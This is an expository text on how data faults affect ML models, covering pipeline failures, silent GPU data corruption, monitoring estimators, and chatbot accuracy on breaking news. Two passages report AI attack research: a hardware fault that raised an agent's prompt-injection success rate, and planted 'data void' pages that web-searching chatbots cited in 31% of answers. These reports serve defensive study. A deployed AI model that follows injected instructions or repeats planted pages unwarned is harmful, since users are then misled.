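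The size of a fault is a poor guide to its effect, which depends on how heavily the model relies on the damaged values and whether other columns carry the same information. Leest and colleagues note that a failed join can wipe out a whole group of columns and do little harm, while a short delay in one other column can do a lot of harm.

Schema changes are another common fault. A schema is the description of a table's columns and what they may contain. If another team renames a column, the pipeline may find nothing under the old name and insert a default value. If the payments team adds a code for a new kind of digital wallet, the model has no training examples with that code. Dmitri Melikyan, who founded a company that sells monitoring software, lists schema changes, missing inputs and new categories among the faults to watch for. Melikyan argues in *Model Monitoring* that traditional monitoring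 does not cover data quality.

Tables that update late contain stale values. If last night's update fails, the churn model scores today's subscribers using yesterday's table. This makes little difference for most people, but it matters for those whose behaviour has just changed, such as someone who stopped listening yesterday, and these are the people a churn model is meant to find. The model can therefore become much less useful even when the average error in the table is small.

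The main field evidence on pipeline failures is a review of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. The review, *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), found that most outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with running the work across many computers. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), by a Google colleague, reports that 30% of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems". The review classified the outages separately by each criterion, so the two groups may overlap.

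McGlohon's list of usual causes includes software releases that engineers had not checked properly, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems. Some of these are internal, since the operator changed the software. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, adds that once a model is stable, quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, shortages of computing resources or faulty settings. This is good reason to look for ordinary software faults before suspecting the model. But the review covers a single pipeline and only the outages that engineers noticed and wrote up, so it can't show how often corrupted data lowers prediction quality without anyone noticing.

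### Documents that a language model retrieves

Retrieved documents can contain errors like any other input. A page may describe a rule that the government has since repealed. Software that converts a table to plain text may separate the numbers from their headings, so that last year's figure appears beside this year's label. Two pages may give different dates for the same event, and the model may use either one without mentioning the conflict. The model may also repeat early news reports that turn out to be false.

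Retrieval is useful because the model can follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training, which gives the right answer when the world has changed since the cutoff. But a system that always follows the document will also repeat the document's errors, even when the model's older knowledge is right. Always preferring the model's knowledge would avoid those errors, but the system would then gain nothing from retrieval.

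Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without retrieval, 95% with a sound document and 20% with a corrupted one. If a share b of the documents is corrupted, accuracy with retrieval is 95 − 75b percent, so retrieval helps as long as fewer than a third of the documents are corrupted. With a tenth corrupted, accuracy is 87.5%, compared with 70% without retrieval, but the system gets some questions wrong that the model would have answered correctly alone. These figures are invented, and the real ones depend on the model and the subject.

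Agents, in which a language model takes a series of actions and uses each result to choose the next, depend even more on fetched data. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, cite experiments in which researchers corrupted the results that tools and other services return to an agent. Some agents changed their plans and recovered, but in other cases the error spread through later steps.

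### Hardware that computes wrongly

Data can also be corrupted during processing. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and the software treats the result as correct. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor fault that led to missing rows in a database. Google engineers published a report on the same problem that year. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both as evidence that such errors come from defects in particular devices and appear only at certain temperatures or levels of use.

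The problem has grown with the hardware used for AI. Meta (2025) estimates that silent data corruption causes about one fault per thousand devices. The rate for random bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, had fallen to one per million.

Training a large model occupies thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, for weeks, so even rare faults become routine. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million monitored GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate of one every week or two while training its Gemini models. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

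Ordinary hardware tests miss many defective chips. The manufacturer's diagnostics caught only two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined. All eight had passed tests before entering service, so the easily detected faults were already gone. Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at the same company in *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) and found that many made errors only in certain operations or with certain ranges of numbers. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

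Error counts from error-correcting memory, which repairs small errors in stored data, showed no relation to these faults, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that memory was not the source. Lei and colleagues did trace one incident to memory, where a single flipped bit had escaped correction. Most of their other cases involved calculation errors, which memory protection does not cover.

Many errors during training do little lasting harm. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed tests for silent corruption. During initial training, the loss, a measure of error, looked the same on both, although the models' internal numbers drifted apart. The researchers then trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks. On one task, the model trained on the healthy machine answered 90.8% of questions correctly, and most of those trained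 on faulty machines came within a percentage point of that. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong. The loss also jumped on two other machines, but earlier in training, and training recovered.

A fault with a small immediate effect can still do lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of the calculation while training two small models. Some errors caused a large rise in loss that then faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier token, led to the largest final losses. Their effects were only modest at first, so an alarm for sudden jumps in loss could miss them.

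A fault in training can explain why a retrained model is worse than the one it replaced, even though the data and code were sound. If an unchanged model gets worse, a training fault can't be the cause, but a fault in the machines that produce its answers can.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected such faults while three language models worked on 13 tasks. Errors that occurred while the model processed the prompt or produced its first token did more harm than later ones. An early error can affect the whole answer because the system stores the processed prompt and reuses it for every later token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

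Rubey and colleagues studied 6,814 agent runs, some with faults and some without. In each faulty run they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the numbers a model learns in training. They chose two because error-correcting memory can repair a single flip. In a test on smart-home commands, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Some failures were obvious, as when the model repeated one token until it reached the length limit. In others the agent remained fluent and issued a valid command with the wrong content, such as a misread number or an unjustified change to a transaction.

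One fault made an agent more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent processes. The attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43%. The agent's score on its ordinary tasks also rose slightly, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the problem. The researchers had picked this fault because an attack had already succeeded with it. Random faults barely changed the average success rate.

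Injected faults may not resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) criticises earlier software experiments for using hypothetical error patterns, and instead simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. Fault-injection experiments also measure only the harm done when a fault is present. If one machine in a thousand had a fault that lowered its accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, average accuracy across the service would fall by only 0.004 points. Silent hardware errors are therefore unlikely to explain a decline that most users notice. They better explain repeated strange answers from one machine, which Meta warns can still reach thousands of people.

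### What data validation catches

Data validation checks incoming data against stated rules before the model uses it. The table applies four common kinds of rule to the churn model, whose listening times should be in hours.

| Check | Example of a rule | Fault it catches | Fault that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Listening time is a number, and payment type comes from a fixed list | A renamed column or an unknown payment code | Minutes in a column meant for hours |
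| Range | Listening time over 30 days is between 0 and 720 hours | 1,200, for someone who listened for 20 hours | 300, for someone who listened for 5 hours |
| Freshness | The table is less than a day old | A table that has stopped updating | A new table built from old events |
| Cross-field | Listening time is at most 24 hours per active day | 300 hours over eight active days | 120 hours over six active days, for someone who listened for 2 hours |

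The range check catches the change of unit only for people who listened for more than 12 hours that month. It misses the change for light listeners, who are the most likely to leave. Still, a few rejected rows are enough to reveal the fault if somebody investigates them. If the software simply discards them, the fault stays hidden and the model keeps giving wrong scores to everyone else.

Cross-field rules are useful because many faults damage one column and leave related ones intact. Leest and colleagues note that databases often use rules in which one column determines another, as a postcode might determine a city. Such a rule doesn't help when both columns come from the same faulty source and are wrong together.

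The zeros from a failed join can pass all four checks. Zero is a number within the allowed range, the table may be new, and zero hours over zero active days is consistent. An unusually high share of zeros in a batch would be suspicious, but it could also mean that people are listening less. A more direct remedy is for the pipeline to record whether each join found a match, so that engineers can tell a missing value from a true zero.

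Rules catch only the faults that someone anticipated. Naveed and colleagues list missing constraints on input data and pipeline bugs among the sources of data-quality problems. McGlohon recommends checking new data as carefully as new software, for example by testing each updated model on labelled data before release. McGlohon also advises teams to tell the owners of their source tables which data they need and when. That could have prevented the change of unit, because the listening team would have known that another team's model depended on hours.

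Validation is weaker for free text. Software can check a document's length, language and date, but those checks won't catch "1.5 mg" corrupted to "15 mg", because both are valid phrases. Catching that error requires a separate fact to compare it with, such as the drug's maximum dose.

Input checks can't detect hardware errors that occur after the data have passed them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the only reliable method is to check the results, for example by repeating a calculation on another chip. Repeating every calculation would take a lot of computation. Lei and colleagues' system runs lightweight checks during training and repeats only suspicious calculations, or compares results that the training software already computes twice. In production it slowed training by 0.86%.

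Stricter rules catch more faults but also reject more true values. If the streaming service lowered its limit from 720 hours to 200, it would catch the change to minutes for anyone who had listened for more than 3 hours and 20 minutes. It would also reject a correct record from a café that plays music for ten hours a day.

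## Telling a changed population from a broken data pipeline

Suppose a music service's records show a sharp fall in listening, with many more subscribers than usual at zero hours for the month. People may really be listening less, in which case the service is about to lose customers, since subscribers who stop listening are more likely to cancel. Or a failed join may have replaced their listening times with zeros, in which case their behaviour and risk of leaving haven't changed. Leest and colleagues use this example to show that the same change in the inputs can have two causes, which affect a model differently and need different responses.

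In an invented example, a reference batch has 1,000 subscribers. Of these, 200 are inactive, and 40% of them leave. The other 800 are active, and 5% of them leave. A crude model predicts that everyone with zero hours will leave. In the new batch, 600 subscribers have zero hours.

| | Reference batch | People listen less | Join fails for a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers with zero recorded hours | 200 | 600 | 600 |
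| Share of them who leave | 40% | 40% | 17% |
| Subscribers with some recorded hours | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Share of them who leave | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of all subscribers who leave | 12% | 26% | 12% |
| Model's F1 score | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The service already has the recorded hours, but they are the same in both cases. Until it also has data on who leaves, it can't determine whether the model's F1 score has risen slightly or fallen by almost half.

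### Why a recording fault looks like concept drift

Leest and colleagues separate two processes. The generating process, P(X, Y), produces the true inputs and outcomes, here people's listening and whether they cancel. The recording process, P(X\*|X), which the paper calls "materialization", turns the true inputs into the values the model receives. A change in habits alters the generating process, and a failed join alters the recording process. The paper leaves aside errors in recording the outcomes because they affect only the measurement of performance.

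Once labels arrive, engineers can measure P(Y|X\*), the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes. If the fault strikes regardless of who will leave, this relation is

P(Y|X\*) = Σ P(Y|X = x) P(X = x|X\*),

where the sum runs over the possible true values x. The first factor is the real relation between listening and leaving. The second is how common each true value is among subscribers with the same recorded value. The failed join changes only the second factor. Before the fault, everyone with a recorded zero was inactive. Afterwards, 400 of the 600 are active listeners, so the share who leave falls from 40% to (200 × 40% + 400 × 5%)/600, or 17%. The same recorded input now goes with a different outcome, which looks like concept drift even though P(Y|X) is unchanged.

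Waiting for labels therefore only partly solves the problem. A figure of 17% would rule out the explanation that people are listening less, but it would not distinguish a failed join from a real change that made inactive subscribers more loyal. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, make the same point about drift detectors that watch a model's error rate.

A churn model retrained on the false zeros would associate zero hours with a 17% risk, and would underestimate the risk of inactive subscribers once somebody fixed the join. But when Sadeghian and colleagues tested policies on a stream with corrupted inputs, a policy that could return to an older model did worse than policies that retrained, possibly because a model fitted to damaged inputs works better on them while the damage lasts.

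### Two estimators with opposite assumptions

Importance weighting, derived earlier, estimates current performance by reweighting the old labelled data to match the new inputs. In the example, each old subscriber with zero hours counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times, and each active one counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. The estimated F1 score is 0.56 whether people are listening less or the join has failed. That estimate is right in the first case but badly wrong in the second, because the method is valid only if a recorded zero means the same thing as it did in the old data.

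Optimal transport is a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. To estimate performance, it pairs new records with old labelled ones so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, then gives each new record its partner's label. This assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. In the example, 200 of the new zeros pair with old zeros, and the other 400 pair with old active subscribers, of whom 5% left. The estimated F1 score is 0.28 whatever the cause, but this is correct only if the join has failed.

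*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) introduced this estimator for problems such as dirt on a camera lens. Dirt changes the picture of a handwritten 4, but the correct answer is still 4. The paper proves that if the shift changes the label probabilities of any record by at most ε, the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true loss, for a loss between 0 and 1. For the dirty lens, ε is close to zero. When an active subscriber really stops listening, the chance of leaving rises from 5% to 40%, so ε is at least 0.35. The guarantee is then almost useless because it allows an error of at least 0.70.

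Leest and colleagues tested both methods on the churn data. They simulated a change in behaviour by oversampling users with low activity, and a broken pipeline with the failed join described earlier. The table shows the average absolute error of the estimated F1 score over 30 draws.

| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
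| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held, and otherwise did worse than assuming no change. When both causes were present, assuming no change beat both methods. That may be partly luck, because the two effects partly cancel out if one cause raises the score and the other lowers it, as in the invented example.

### What the inputs cannot settle

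Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) give a simple proof in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* that recorded inputs may not reveal whether the population changed or the pipeline broke. Suppose half of a population has a characteristic that should be recorded as a 1, but the pipeline records half of those 1s as 0s. A quarter of the records then show a 1. The same is true if only a quarter of the population has the characteristic and the pipeline works correctly. The two distributions are identical, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however much data it uses. Choosing between the explanations requires either an assumption about which process changed or information from outside the recorded inputs.

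Zhou and colleagues worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many patients had probably been vaccinated at places such as pharmacies that did not report to the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump even though the patients had not changed.

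Zhou and colleagues show that a model can be adjusted for missing values if the population is assumed to be unchanged and the values to go missing at random. Under those assumptions, the change in the share of non-zero values shows how many more values the records are losing. In the music example that share fell from 80% to 40%, which would mean that half of the active subscribers' listening times had vanished. The calculation would wrongly give the same answer if people were listening less. The researchers also tested their adjustments on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, moving it between two hospitals that probably differed in their patients as well as in their missing data. The adjusted models ranked patients by risk less accurately than the unadjusted one.

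The inputs often contain useful evidence of a fault, because real data have many columns and a fault may leave a pattern that people's behaviour would not. If half of last month's heaviest listeners drop to exactly zero on the same day, a failed join is far more likely than a change in their habits. But this inference depends on knowing how listeners normally behave, and it fails for faults that resemble ordinary behaviour, such as an app update that loses a third of everyone's listening events.

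Rules based only on the values can also raise false alarms. Sadeghian and colleagues found that a single limit on how long a column may stay constant flagged genuine seasonal runs of zeros as a stuck data feed. They had to set a separate limit for each column, based on its history.

### Reproducing the fault on labelled data

Leest and colleagues' remedy uses information about the pipeline to recreate current conditions on the reference batch, where the labels are known. It has six steps:

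1. Engineers make the pipeline log how it produced each row: whether a join found a match, how old the table was, and which version of the software ran.
2. They compare these logs between the reference batch and the new batch. If the share of failed joins has risen from zero to 50%, the recording process has changed.
3. They reproduce the fault on the reference batch. For a failed join, they blank the affected columns in a random half of the rows and fill in the pipeline's usual defaults. For a late table, they substitute the older version that the model would have received.
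4. They weight the reference rows to match the current population, using only values that the fault did not affect, such as age and country. If joins fail at random, they can also use the activity of subscribers whose join succeeded.
5. They run the model on the altered rows and score it against the known labels. This gives the estimate of current performance.
6. To value a repair, they run the test again without that one fault and keep everything else the same. The difference between the two scores is the expected gain.

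In the invented example, the logs would show 500 failed joins. Of the 500 subscribers whose join succeeded, 20% would be inactive, as before, so there is no sign that the population has changed. Setting a random half of the reference rows to zero gives an F1 score of 0.28, and repairing the join would add 0.22. If people were also listening less, so that 600 subscribers were truly inactive, the same repair would add only 0.09, raising the score from 0.47 to 0.56, and engineers who ignored the change in population would overestimate the repair's benefit.

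A log of failed joins is useful partly because it shows which values are missing. Zhou and colleagues prove that with this information, and if values go missing at random, the problem becomes ordinary covariate shift. Importance weighting could then correct for the shift, but the reference batch may contain no failed joins to weight, so step 3 supplies them.

### How well the method works

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets and on three prediction tasks with dated records: churn, taxi journey times and loan defaults. The data already contained differences in population, and the researchers added six kinds of fault. The combined method usually estimated current performance most accurately. For churn with missing data, its average error in F1 was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting, 0.112 for assuming no change and 0.157 for optimal transport. An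 error of 0.068 is still large enough to hide a real decline. One exception was loan defaults with missing data, where assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

Estimates of the gain from repair were more accurate. In the same churn test, their average error was 0.016 with weighting for the population and 0.024 without it. Weighting reduced this error for every combination of dataset, type of fault and performance measure.

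A simulated twelve-week deployment of the churn model, with five faults, shows how such estimates could help engineers rank repairs. In week 6, the join to the profile table was failing for a substantial share of subscribers, but fixing it would have gained little. The most valuable repair that week was to fix a changed mapping of payment codes. In week 9, it was to correct the units of the money columns, which the method ranked first. Without population weighting, that repair appeared slightly harmful. In week 12, updating an out-of-date activity table would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have caught fewer of the subscribers who left.

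The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without the added faults, and that week's churn rate was nearly double the previous week's. Weighting can reproduce a population change only as far as the unaffected columns reflect it.

The method is less accurate when logs are incomplete, but it is still useful. With four faults present at once, the average error fell as engineers identified more of them. With only one identified, the method still beat importance weighting on every dataset and measure, and its estimate of the gain from a repair was more accurate than assuming no gain.

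These tests favoured the method because the researchers simulated the faults, used pipelines with few steps, and assumed that engineers diagnosed the faults correctly. The results show what is possible with good logs, but not how well the method would work on real incidents.

### Sudden changes and lineage records

How abruptly the data changed gives some evidence of the cause. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) notes that sudden changes often follow a failed sensor or a replaced component. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring framework for search and recommendation systems, raises an alert even when a stable quality score suddenly improves, because a data problem is the more likely explanation.

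Data faults are common, so a sudden change in the data is a good reason to check the pipeline first. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, and data faults were the main type of failure in six of the groups. But a public holiday or a rival's sale can also change how people behave within a day, and a fault can spread slowly as users install a faulty update. One team in the focus groups took months to discover that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data.

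Another clue is how widespread the change is. In one incident from the focus groups, every customer group changed at once, which hinted early on at an internal fault. The cause turned out to be an outage in an upstream system. This clue can also mislead, since a price rise could affect every group too.

Lineage records are stronger evidence because they show which tables and transformations produced each value. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical investigation into a fall in recorded activity. The engineers find no change in users' ages, no public holiday and no difference between customer groups. They follow the lineage records to a table of listening sessions, where a software update has left one field empty in about 35% of events. When they rerun the calculation on data from before the update, activity returns to normal. The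 rerun matters because the timing of the update alone would not prove that it caused the fall.

This is consistent with the argument that inputs alone can't identify the cause, because lineage is information from outside the inputs. But many teams don't have lineage in a usable form. Participants in only two of the seven focus groups had graphs of how data moved through their pipelines. One participant said that the team tracked versions of its settings but that nobody automatically matched those versions to sharp changes in the data.

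Lineage can also trace data back only as far as the company's own records. If a phone app stops reporting some of the songs it plays, the first table in the pipeline will be missing events even though every later step works correctly. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes this boundary as ambiguous, because a shift there could come from an internal fault or a real change outside. The possible results of its tracing procedure include "Cannot Determine". The service would then need a separate measure of listening, such as the amount of data its servers send out. If that traffic is steady while recorded listening has halved, the records are probably wrong.

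## Surges of questions about recent events

A music service's customers usually change their habits over weeks or months, but the questions a chatbot receives can change within an hour, when many people ask about something that has just happened. Under the working definition, such a surge is a recency spike only if it raises the share of all questions that are about recent events.

Several other changes in traffic look similar:

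- Seasonality recurs on a schedule. Questions about tax returns rise before every filing deadline, so last year's data already contain the pattern.
- Slow drift takes months, as when a new programming language gradually gains users.
- A traffic surge with an unchanged mix brings more questions of every kind. It leaves average accuracy where it was, unless the servers struggle with the load.
- Renewed interest in an old subject, such as a film about the moon landings, changes the mix, but the model's training data cover the subject.

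### A question whose answer changed

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Until then, "Nicolás Maduro" had been the correct answer to "Who is president of Venezuela?" for more than a decade. In an example of concept drift, the same answer then became misleading at best unless it mentioned the capture.

The question presumably also became far more common. A rise in frequency alone is covariate shift, which is probably what happened with other questions about Venezuela. For example, more people may have asked about the country's oil reserves, but the size of the reserves had not changed.

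Interest in the event fades within days or weeks, and the question becomes rare again. But the old answer stays wrong, so a model with an earlier cutoff will need retrieval to answer correctly for as long as it is in use.

During the spike, the correct answer may be unsettled. In the hours after a head of state's capture, it may be unclear who holds the office, and the best reply describes the situation without naming a successor. A test with one fixed answer can't score that reply fairly.

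### What the mix does to accuracy

Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions about older matters correctly and 70% of questions about recent events. On an ordinary day, 5% of its questions concern recent events, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%. If a spike raises their share to 40%, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. The model has not changed, so the whole fall of 8.75 points comes from the change in the mix of questions.

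The number of wrong answers rises much faster if the new questions come on top of the usual traffic. Suppose the chatbot normally receives a million questions a day, 50,000 of them about recent events. If the other 950,000 stay the same, questions about recent events must rise to about 633,000 to make up 40% of the total. Wrong answers then nearly quadruple, from 62,500 a day to 237,500.

A share of 40% is deliberately extreme. According to the NZ Herald, the company behind the web search chatbot Perplexity said in July 2024 that less than 3% of its searches concerned current events. A rise from 5% to 10% would cause a drop of only 1.25 points.

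The calculation also treats recent questions as many separate ones, whereas in a spike people ask much the same thing. Suppose the extra 35% of traffic consists entirely of the question "Has the US captured Maduro?" Overall accuracy rises to 95.5% if the chatbot always gets it right and falls to 60.5% if it always gets it wrong. In practice the wording and the replies vary, so the result would probably lie between these figures. But average accuracy across many news stories is a poor predictor of accuracy on a single story.

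### Accuracy on ordinary recent news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of accuracy on questions about recent events. For 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected the day's articles from six regional services of BBC News, each in a different language. A language model turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per region per day, or 2,100 in total, with five options each. Every question was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. Six chatbots with web search switched on answered all the questions, usually within a day of the article's publication.

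The researchers also tested four of the chatbots on English questions that contained a false premise. The table shows the results of both tests, in percent.

| Chatbot | Correct, all regions | Correct, Hindi | Correct despite a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 90.0 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 88.0 | 55 | 80 |
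| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 82.0 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 75.4 | 19 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 54.6 | – | – |

Four of the six chatbots scored above 90% on ordinary questions. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its lead of less than a point over Grok 4 means little. All six systems date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

Multiple-choice questions overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because a system can eliminate options or recognise an answer that it would not have found. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the five answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 71% without them. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the ranking stayed the same. One day is a small sample, but the lower figure is closer to ordinary use, because people who ask a chatbot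 about the news don't supply possible answers.

Switching off web search on the US and Canadian questions lowered the chatbots' accuracy by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. This is still well above the 20% expected from guessing, because many stories concern people and disputes that the models already knew about. Background knowledge helps much less when questions have no answer options. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested nine models on questions about events of November and December 2025. Without search, the models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% correctly.

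Most of the remaining errors in the BBC test concerned retrieval. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found no useful page. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the right subject that gave different details. It had misread the correct source in only 3.3%. All three judges agreed on only about half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. The chatbot's model may also be responsible for some of the retrieval errors, because in many systems the model writes the search terms and chooses which results to use.

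Accuracy on Hindi questions averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English sources. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, they answered from English sources, which gave 10–12%, rather than from the BBC's Hindi article, which gave 7%. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions. Part of the gap has other explanations. The Hindi service carried more local stories, which were harder in every language, and the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results.

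A similar bias could matter when a spike concerns a country that the English-language press covers thinly. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared search engines with language models on 1,901 events in nine countries, including Venezuela. For local users, 41.3% of the news sources that search engines returned were domestic, and the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for language models. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were right.

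Suzgun and colleagues measured performance on recent questions during an ordinary fortnight, not during a spike. Every question was recent, so their results can replace the invented 70% in the example above, but they can't show how the mix of recent and older questions changes. Each question also came from a published BBC article, so at least one reliable account existed, which may not be true in the first hour of a major event. A day later, questions about a president's capture may be easier than the average news question, because thousands of outlets will have covered it and retrieval failed most often on local details.

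### When the system does not search

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes how the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about Maduro's capture hours after the raid on Caracas. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela. Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

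Wired called such answers "expected behavior", given the models' knowledge cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024. On January 5, the Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was presumably the same both times. The Tow Center disagrees with Wired and attributes the difference to search routing, the automated step that decides whether a question needs a web search.

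Chatbots use a router to decide whether to search because searching takes computing power and delays the reply. The router predicts from the question and its context whether the model's own knowledge is enough. Companies don't publish how their routers work, but a sudden event can make this prediction wrong in the same way as any other. On almost any day in the previous decade, skipping the search for "Who is president of Venezuela?" would have saved time and done no harm, but on January 3 it became a mistake.

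Perplexity's explanation also concerned routing. A spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". It therefore used fewer resources to answer it, which could lead to an answer based on stale data. So a system can offer search on every question and still route some questions to a process that uses fewer resources.

The re-test is good evidence that the cutoff alone did not cause the error, but it doesn't prove that routing did. Coverage had grown over the two days, and OpenAI may have changed something. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that he tried ChatGPT only a couple of hours after reading about Wired's test and found the error apparently fixed. He assumes that OpenAI's staff had patched it, but gives no direct evidence. The answers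 may also have differed by chance.

A shortage of sources is a less likely explanation. Marcus points out that accurate reports already existed when Wired asked, and that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. ChatGPT therefore probably either didn't search or didn't use what it found, and only someone with access to OpenAI's logs could tell which.

Marcus argues that language models correlate words from their training data and have no stable picture of the world to revise, so search and manual fixes only cover up the problem one case at a time. That may explain why a model without search denies an event instead of admitting that it doesn't know. But it doesn't explain why some chatbots, which are also built on language models, succeeded on the same morning.

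Tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that search software can greatly affect how accurately a model answers. Their main test has 200 questions checked by a person, most of which require details from several articles. With the researchers' own search software, which allowed five searches and five page visits per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 74%. With the search services sold by the models' developers, Claude's score fell to 40% and GPT-5.2's rose to 90%. The researchers couldn't control how many searches those services made, so they can't say what caused the differences.

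A model can also try to search and fail. Kimi K2 Thinking used the wrong format for search or browsing commands on 44% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for the most reliable models. Raising the search limit from one to three increased DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking's accuracy from 48.5% to 80.5%, though part of that gain came from models breaking the rules when the limit was tight. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy dropped from 82% to 67% when the limit rose from five searches to seven.

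Zhang and colleagues left out questions whose answers might change as events unfold, and drew on articles published up to 11 days after each event. Their results show how much depends on search, but not how well search works in the first hours after an event.

The dispute over whether the Maduro error was "expected behavior" is partly about responsibility. Engineers could have predicted that ChatGPT would answer some questions about current events without searching. CJR calls the error a product defect and argues that its predictability is no excuse, because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose when to search, and users can neither see nor control that choice. An error can be both predictable and a defect, but the training cutoff is a poor excuse when OpenAI sells ChatGPT as able to search for newer information.

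### Few, wrong and planted sources

Searching helps only if good pages exist. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries that turn up few or no results. *Data Voids*, by Golebiewski and boyd, explains that most voids are harmless until something like a breaking news event makes many people search for the same term. The breaking-news void is one of the paper's five types. According to Nieman Lab's 2019 summary, manipulators exploit it by producing content for terms that are "suddenly spiking". The breaking-news void is the closest established idea to a recency spike, though it describes a shortage of pages, not a change in the mix of questions.

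The void exists because people start searching within minutes of an event, while reporters may need hours to confirm what happened. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims that left-wing groups were responsible appeared online before official information did, and searches for the town's name returned them. Search engines make the problem worse because they tend to favour new pages.

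In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such pages reach a chatbot's answer. They created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and put related questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. On sites that search engines could find more easily, the figure was 42.3%. Only about a quarter of the planted material that the chatbots cited or used came with a warning.

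Breaking news was only one of the five kinds of void in this experiment, so the 31% is not an estimate for recency spikes. The researchers also assumed that users' questions would contain the words that the planted page targeted. During a recency spike, too, one page can be enough when there is little else to find. A reader of a traditional list of results might notice that every link leads to an obscure site, but a fluent paragraph hides this.

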